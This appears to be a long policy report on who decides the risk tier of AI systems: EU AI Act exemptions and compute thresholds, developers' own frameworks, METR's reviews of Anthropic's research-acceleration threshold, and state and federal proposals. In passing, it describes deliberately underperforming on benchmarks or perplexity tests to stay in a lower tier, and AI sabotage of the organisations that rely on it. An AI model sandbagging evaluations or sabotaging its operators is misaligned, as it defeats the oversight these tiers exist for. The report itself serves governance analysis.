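These examples could still change. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (*Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, 2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, but there was no sign of them by early December. Even the final version won't be binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities must use the guidelines when they check an exemption, so a provider that departs from them takes a risk.

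### What the provider has to record

A provider that relies on an exception must document its assessment before it sells the system. In this document, the provider describes the system's intended purpose, explains why the system would otherwise be high-risk, names the exception and shows that the system doesn't profile people. Authorities can ask for the document at any time. The provider must also register the system in an EU database.

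Amendments that took effect in July 2026 shortened the registration form. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), drops from it the short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of countries where the system is on sale. Lawmakers wanted to cut costs, though they called the registration itself "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability.

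The provider probably saves little, since it still has to write the full assessment. Outsiders lose more, because a rejected job applicant, or a competitor that follows the high-risk rules, will see that a company claims an exemption but not why. In export control, a competitor's complaint helped officials find explosive detectors that Commerce had classed too low. Such a complaint is harder to write without knowing what the provider argued.

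### How an authority corrects the class

Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. The European Commission's *Article 80* sets out what such an authority does about a doubtful exemption:

1. If it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk, it evaluates the system against the four exceptions and the guidelines.
2. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements within a period that the authority can set.
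3. If people also use the system in other countries, it tells the Commission and the other member states what it found and what it ordered.
4. If the provider doesn't comply in time, the authority can fine it and take provisional measures, such as restricting sales.

A provider that deliberately misclassified its system to avoid the requirements faces a fine even if it then complies, while one that made an honest mistake only has to comply. The written assessment will therefore matter, because it shows what the provider was thinking before anyone challenged the classification. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is the lower of the two figures for small and medium-sized companies and, since the amendments, for somewhat larger ones.

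The provider's own classification stands until the authority makes a finding, so the system can stay on sale without the high-risk safeguards. Article 80 sets no deadline for the authority's evaluation. As with class I medical devices, the main weakness is that someone first has to notice the mistake.

The amendments also gave part of this work to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises AI. The Office now has exclusive responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For example, a national authority supervises a CV-ranking tool that a start-up builds on another company's model, but the AI Office supervises an identical tool sold by the model's developer. A national authority that suspects the developer's tool breaches the rules can ask the AI Office to act, and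 the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

The split also determines which court hears a dispute. A provider that disagrees with a national authority goes to that country's courts, which can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the Act. A provider that disagrees with the AI Office has to go to the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

Before finding a breach, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file, except for confidential and internal documents. The company can also offer commitments. The Office can make these binding and close the case without ruling on the original classification. The FDA's dispute with WHOOP ended in roughly this way.

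### Why nobody has tested this yet

The high-risk rules should have begun to apply in August 2026. The amendments postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses on the Annex III list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under other EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
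| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over model providers | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |

Systems already on sale when the high-risk rules start will stay outside them until their design changes significantly. A company that launches a CV-ranking tool in November 2027, for example, can avoid the classification question until it makes such a change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

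The member states may need the extra time. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would serve as their single contact point for market surveillance. By March 2026 only eight had done so, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that cites the European Parliament's think tank.

### How often is the class unclear?

Good evidence on how many AI systems sit near a boundary between classes is hard to find. When the Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, but the number of borderline systems can't be worked out from the expected size of the classes.

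Indirect evidence suggests that lawmakers and officials expect many doubtful cases. The Commission's draft guidance on the Annex III uses alone is well over 100 pages long. In the 2026 amendments, Parliament and the Council conceded that the Act's definition of "safety component" wasn't clear enough for providers to tell whether their systems were high-risk.

The rewritten definition of a safety component settled some of those doubts. AI that a product uses only for convenience, efficiency or performance is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that only saves energy in a lift should now fall in the lower-risk class. But if a fault in it could stop the lift between floors, the maker has to decide whether that endangers anyone, so the argument moves from the software's purpose to the effects of its failure.

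Once the rules apply, the EU database will show how many providers claim an exemption, and authorities will know how many they have overturned. A low number of overturned claims could mean that providers classify well or that authorities rarely check. A better study would give the same product descriptions to several authorities and count how often they disagree.

### When does a model pose systemic risk?

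For models, the Act starts from capability instead of use. It defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video. The consultation draft had used 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick. The Commission was able to raise the figure tenfold within a few months because the number is in its guidelines and not in the law.

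The higher class is for general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose providers must assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with biological weapons. A model enters this class under the European Commission's *Article 51* if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

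A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens stays below the line, at about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 17 trillion tokens it would use

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which puts it just over.

A provider whose model is near the compute threshold has some discretion in how it counts compute. In its FAQ, the European Commission lets providers estimate compute from either the model's architecture or the hardware they used. Providers must include the compute they used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, but they don't have to include the compute used to train that other model.

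A company that modifies someone else's model can become its provider too. As a rough test, it does if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute and the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations instead.

### Notice and rebuttal

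Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model passes the training compute threshold, or once the provider knows that it will. Providers plan large training runs well in advance, and the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they begin, so the notice can arrive while the model is still in training.

With the notice, the provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might submit test results showing that the model is much less capable than the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the provider throughout, and the Commission must reject arguments that aren't sufficiently substantiated. The provider generally can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers a risk to exist even when it is well managed.

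A provider that notifies before training ends has no finished model to test, so its first argument would have to rely on predictions. The Commission has eased this problem by saying that it may consider later information and that its decision may set out conditions for reassessing the model.

The systemic-risk duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition, even while a rebuttal is pending. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the duties end only from that day. Like the makers of titanium dioxide, the provider can keep selling during the dispute but has to follow the stricter rules. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so the provider bears nearly all the cost of any delay.

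A rebuttal is most likely to appeal to a company whose model is slightly over the threshold and some way behind the leaders. Developers of the most advanced models would have little to argue. In a more general criticism of the AI Office, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) writes that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these decisions. In a rebuttal, a provider could use that freedom to choose the tests on which its model looks weakest. The AI Office can demand access and run its own tests, but it would need the staff to do so.

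### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can also designate a model as belonging to the higher class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. This route is meant for models that are more capable or influential than expected from their compute. The Commission can also use it when a provider should have reported a model but didn't. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, and for AI agents a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

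After a designation, the provider must wait six months before requesting a reassessment. It must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission has to take a request into account but doesn't have to reassess the designation.

New reasons for reassessment should be fairly easy to find, since a model can fall well behind the leading ones in six months. But under Article 52, only providers of designated models have the right to request reassessment. A provider whose model passed the compute threshold and whose rebuttal failed has no such right and depends on whatever conditions the Commission included in its rejection.

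Article 52 doesn't create an appeal either, but a provider can use the ordinary route for challenging EU decisions. It can ask the General Court to annul a designation or a rejection, then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A lawsuit doesn't normally suspend the decision.

In the titanium dioxide case, the first judgment came 33 months after the Commission published the classification. At that pace, a provider could win long after it had stopped selling the model. As in that case, the judges would mainly check what evidence the Commission had considered, so a provider's best chance would be a test result that officials had ignored. If the Commission never answered a rebuttal, there would be no decision for the court to annul, and the provider would have to sue the Commission for failing to act.

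### What has happened since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August. It can now demand documents, access models for testing, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They concerned security and copyright practices, according to Global Relay's *EU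 requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Neither topic is classification, but the answers could help the Office notice a model that a provider should have reported.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's page for the article doesn't link to such a list. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) doesn't mention a list or a designation, and names no models when explaining the new enforcement powers. Neither page reports a decision on any rebuttal.

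Some disputes over classification may be happening in private. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, officials say providers have been sending information since 2025. The officials call "technical compliance dialogues" their first tool of choice. A provider could have argued about its model's class in one of these dialogues. Other providers with similar models can't learn from that argument, and outsiders can't check which models are in the class.

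A model's release date doesn't reliably show which duties apply. The Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large training run as one model. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a version released under a new name in late 2026 may still be in the transition period. Outsiders might need unpublished training details to tell whether it is.

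The alternative route through the scientific panel is very new, since the panel had only recently first met when enforcement began. The AI Office may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

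### Is compute a good measure?

A compute threshold is easy to apply, but the Act's preamble, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

The rules for counting compute give one reason to doubt that it meets this standard. A company can train a small model on text written by a much larger one, and the small model may pick up many of the larger one's abilities. The small model's official total leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so the small model could be far more capable than its total suggests. A developer can also make a finished model more useful by connecting it to software tools, which may add little or nothing to its training compute.

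It is easier to correct the classification of a model wrongly treated as posing systemic risk than to catch one that was wrongly left out. A provider whose model is above the threshold has to notify the Commission, and has a strong motive to say so if the model is unremarkable. Providers below the threshold don't have to notify anyone about systemic risk, so the Commission or the scientific panel has to discover that a model is unusually capable, perhaps only after its release.

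Critics of a fixed compute threshold also have to say whether it should rise or fall. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP with only 1.25 × 10²⁴. If the aim is to cover every model that can do something dangerous, the threshold should fall. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which tend to use more compute each year. If the aim is to cover only models with those capabilities, the threshold should rise, or it will include more and more models that are far behind the most advanced.

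The preamble doesn't say whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. US officials faced a similar choice with the limits on computer exports, and mostly adjusted them to keep up with the computers on sale.

The Commission has studied other ways to classify models. Its research centre assembled a pool of experts in 2024 and 2025, and the Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) lists six reports, including one on compute thresholds and another on a broader framework for sorting general-purpose models. Article 51 allows the Commission to change the threshold and to supplement it with benchmarks and other indicators. Benchmarks would measure capability more directly, but a provider could stay in the lower class by training or testing its model so that it scored badly.

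The Commission can change the threshold by adopting a delegated act, a measure that amends certain details of a law without a full new law. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. A change could therefore take up to six months after the Commission adopts it, unless both say sooner that they won't object. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. That month's amendments changed much of the Act but not Articles 51 and 52.

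## Who decides which capability tier a frontier AI model belongs to?

Frontier AI developers also sort their models into tiers, based on what the models can do rather than how much compute was used to train them. Each developer defines the tiers in its own framework, runs most of the tests and decides which tier each model belongs to. California and New York have passed laws about these frameworks, but neither state lets an official move a model to another tier.

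### Three developers, three sets of tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two tiers for each kind of danger the company tracks. "High" covers abilities that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" covers abilities that could open up new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends what to do, and top management makes the final decision.

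Google DeepMind calls its tiers critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches a level when it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. An internal governance body decides whether the safeguards are adequate. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Google lists Gemini 4 Argon as having reached neither of its two levels for AI research, one for speeding it up and one for automating it.

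Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) currently sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic used to attach a fixed list of safeguards to each level but found these lists too rigid. It now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk.

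Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Leaving the tests open lets it adopt better ones as they appear, but it also means that outsiders can't rerun an agreed test and compare the score.

Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to protect its public mission. The board and the Trust have to approve a risk report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers. The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust,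 according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market prospectus.

### When the tests are inconclusive

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cybersecurity. After new tests and expert assessments of a model called Astra, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It then gathered more evidence and placed Astra in the Critical tier in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. This was the first time it had put a model in that tier. OpenAI believed that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

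OpenAI disclosed its doubt about the classification before resolving it, which gave security teams some warning. The company still decided by itself how much evidence it needed to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm classification.

Anthropic handled a similar doubt by adding a requirement that applied regardless of a model's tier. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Staff can compare a new model with an old one more easily than they can tell whether it would dramatically accelerate research. However, the reporting requirement doesn't include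 all the safeguards of the higher tier.

### Doubling the pace of AI progress

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. The first is met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the earlier rate. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

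Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, developers use three times as much compute each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. At double the rate it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. More generally, if *a* is the acceleration,

growth in one year = 9ᵃ.

An acceleration of 1.5 gives 27-fold annual growth, and 1.97 gives about 76-fold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small compared with the likely error in any estimate of the pace of AI research.

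The result also depends on which earlier rate is used for comparison. Anthropic compares the current pace with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three model generations. Suppose progress once ran at 1.2 units a year, slowed to 1.0 and then rose to 2.0. The new pace is twice the slow rate but about 1.7 times the fastest earlier rate.

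In July 2026 Anthropic also said that AI would not meet the threshold by merely offsetting a slowdown in progress, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of AI dramatically improving itself. For example, if the rate of progress would have halved as the easy ideas ran out, but AI tools kept it at the old pace, AI would be doubling what the rate would otherwise have been, but progress would be no faster than before. The company conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

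Anthropic's August risk report described the company's position as of 15 July, applying a definition whose new wording had taken effect one week earlier, on 8 July.

### METR's two reviews

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had already challenged Anthropic on automated research in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its size and framing, and because people have difficulty judging how much AI speeds up their own work. METR also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

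Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* (2026), the public version of its August assessment, that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

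In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR accepted that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. The disagreement was therefore mainly about how openly Anthropic should have described a close call.

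The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers a later date and is based on much more evidence. Over 11 weeks, METR studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data and staffing figures, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from a score that combines many tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Brinsa give these figures:

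| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 |
| Range for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range for other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from other developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | about 2 |

The main estimate looks close to the threshold, but most alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. METR settled on about 2 partly because of evidence it couldn't publish. The team added that neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised it.

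METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Staff guessed in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This figure is a poor guide to the company's progress, because an experiment that takes an hour to write may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

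METR limited its finding to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable answers. It's unclear how far the finding applies to open-ended work, such as choosing which research idea to pursue. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### How "not yet" became "met"

Anthropic changed its position in the prospectus it had filed in order to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions:

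- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past. The same version included the warning that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

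Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. The day before the final version, Anthropic had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one was about a single model and the other was about the direction of the company's research.

It makes sense to let expectations count because a benchmark can reveal faster progress only after researchers have trained the better models, when the period that called for extra care has partly passed. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company has not disclosed which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The material it made METR leave out also included forecasts for future models.

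The determination's practical effect is also unclear. Under the policy, Anthropic must get an external review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold only because of models it expects to build, perhaps none of its current models qualifies. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

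Most of Anthropic's other plans at this threshold are projects rather than limits. They include ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development work, and better tests of its own safeguards. It has promised to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The threshold alone did not require such a pause.

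### Who could have challenged the August judgement?

Anthropic's employees were in the best position to object. The company must give at least 200 of them the unredacted report, and any employee can anonymously report a possible breach of the policy. But an employee who thought the acceleration was 2.1 rather than 1.97 would be disputing an estimate, which isn't obviously a breach. The Responsible Scaling Officer is also responsible for interpreting the policy.

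The Trust can demand an outside review at any time. It must approve the reviewer, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewer can publish disagreements but can't change the classification.

The terms of such reviews are still developing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the November work, METR got far more data and the right to disclose that redactions had been made, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

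The company explained that the removed details could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Anyone who wants to contest the result therefore has to trust METR about the most important part of the evidence.

Outsiders had less evidence. As Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change in pace. The scores of unreleased models made that argument much harder to sustain. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

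Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She made this case in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) on 6 November, four days before the company announced its change of position. Her case was easier to make because the definition requires only that AI's role in the doubling be plausible.

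In August a challenger could also have argued from the words "observe or expect". An indicator at 1.97 doesn't prove that progress had already doubled, but if Anthropic expected its next models to speed up research further, that could have been enough. The best evidence would have been its internal forecasts from July, but only people inside the company, and later METR, could see such material.

### Two thresholds for biological weapons

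Anthropic's two weapons thresholds differ mainly in whom a model could help. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage.

The higher threshold covers new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The user is a team with recent PhDs and millions of dollars. The model has to replace an expert whom the team would otherwise need to recruit from perhaps a few hundred leading specialists worldwide. Anthropic's baseline is what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023, so the standard stays the same as newer models become ordinary tools.

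Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as reaching the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The thresholds are far enough apart for both judgements to be right. A model could guide a graduate through work others have already done without being able to supply a specialist's original ideas.

Testing for the higher threshold is much harder. To test how much a model helps beginners, evaluators can give two groups the same harmless laboratory tasks and let only one group use the model. A direct test of the higher threshold would have a team develop a new weapon, which no responsible evaluator would allow. Evaluators instead have to split the work into safe pieces and judge from the results whether a model could do all of it.

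Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with Anthropic about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. Models might do well on separate pieces for several generations and then suddenly become able to combine them. In that case, a reassuring result for one model would be weak evidence about its successor.

An independent biologist would struggle to challenge the result using the public version of the model, because Anthropic's safeguards are supposed to block the most relevant questions. The biologist would need access to a version without those safeguards.

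Putting a model in the wrong tier would change less at Anthropic than the definitions suggest. For both thresholds, the company plans protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include software that screens requests and controls on who can get an exemption. At the higher threshold, it would also extend these protections to more uses and share warnings about specific threats with policymakers. Its recommendations for the whole industry go much further and would probably require security that can stop well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic won't commit to following them on its own.

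### What state law adds

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds and assess whether a model has reached one. They must follow the framework, review it every year and publish the reasons for any material change within 30 days.

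Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can be liable for ignoring its own framework or for making a false or misleading statement about its compliance. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably protect many close judgements about a threshold. A company that sets a threshold too high and then applies it faithfully faces little risk of a penalty.

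Anthropic deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents that only partly overlap with its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a breach of the policy isn't necessarily a breach of the framework that the state enforces.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said it imposes similar duties to publish safety protocols, requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The oversight office could publicly criticise a weak protocol, which would be a useful check, though much weaker than the power to reclassify a model.

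From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise lawmakers each year on whether to update the legal definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Those definitions determine which companies the law covers. The companies set the boundaries between their own tiers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, with no public comment period. Between April and July 2026, the company revised its threshold for automated research twice and its threshold for new weapons once.

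### Proposals for federal power

Some proposals would take part of the decision away from the developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". This worry is common when an industry leader helps write the rules, since large companies can usually bear the cost more easily than smaller rivals.

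Outside evaluators working inside the company could see the evidence before the decision, whereas METR's review of the July models came out almost four months after the date it covered. The proposed delay would also give these evaluators time to object. However, somebody would have to decide what counts as a "much stronger" model, and a developer in a hurry would have reason to describe its new model as a small improvement.

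A bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress was more cautious. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

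Under the court test, the government would have to prove its case mostly with evidence from the company. The word "imminent" would make this harder, because an official might be able to show that a model could help design a new weapon, but not that anyone was about to use it that way.

### Could one number replace the tiers?

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

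To calculate perplexity, researchers show a model a text and record the probability it gave to each word before seeing it. (In practice they use tokens, which are often parts of words.) Suppose a text has three words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, and perplexity is its inverse:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(1/3) = 4.

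On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually follow, so its perplexity is lower.

Perplexity is a single number, which makes it attractive after the argument over 1.97. It is easy to measure, and researchers can track it while a model is still in training. It also keeps falling as models improve, whereas ordinary benchmark scores stop being useful once every model gets nearly everything right.

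Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and offered to work with other developers on the idea. But Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. This can make the model far better at programming or research without a matching fall in perplexity.

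Kaplan expects developers to respond to a limit on perplexity by using more reinforcement learning. Nvidia responded similarly to export limits on chips by designing the H20 to fit under them.

Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. For example, a developer close to a limit could train its model to predict the test text slightly worse while leaving its other abilities intact. Keeping the text secret would make this harder, but then outsiders couldn't check the result. OpenAI's published record uses its private code, which other companies can't use to test their models. Developers would need a common text and someone they all trust to keep it and run the test.

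Officials would also have to decide which level of perplexity calls for which safeguards. A lower perplexity means that a model predicts the chosen text better, but officials couldn't tell from it whether the model had become more useful to a novelist or to someone building a weapon. They would probably still need separate tests for biology, hacking and automated research to set the limits, and developers and reviewers already disagree about those tests.

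## Which of these procedures would work for AI capability tiers?

AI developers currently place their own models in tiers. A government that wanted a say in those decisions could borrow from existing procedures, which differ from one another on all five points of comparison.

| Procedure | Who decides | Burden of proof | Time taken | Interim status | Effect on later cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
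| US De Novo request | FDA | Maker | 278 days on average (fiscal 2025) | Product stays off the market | Binds the whole device type |
| US device reclassification | FDA | Whoever wants the change | 30 months for surgical staplers | Old class applies | Binds the whole device type |
| Helsinki procedure | National authorities, by vote | No set rule | About 5.5 months without a deadlock | Each country decides | Guidance only |
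| EU chemical classification | European Commission, after an expert opinion | Whoever proposes it | 45 months for titanium dioxide | Suppliers' own classification until adoption, then the new one | Binds every supplier |
| US commodity jurisdiction request | State Department | Exporter | Median of 118 days (1998–2001) | Stricter export rules generally apply | Guides other exporters |
| EU AI Act rebuttal | European Commission | Provider | No deadline | Higher class applies | Covers one model |
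| Developer's own framework | Company leaders | Company sets it | No deadline | Company decides | Binds no other company |

The three procedures whose decisions are binding for a whole type of product all took nine months or more. The Helsinki procedure and the State Department were quicker, but other companies can use their answers only as guidance. This trade-off is awkward for AI, because a developer may release several successors to a model before a slow decision arrives.

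### How far AI moves during a dispute

Suppose some measure of AI progress doubles every *d* months. During a procedure that lasts *T* months, it grows by

growth factor = 2^(T/d).

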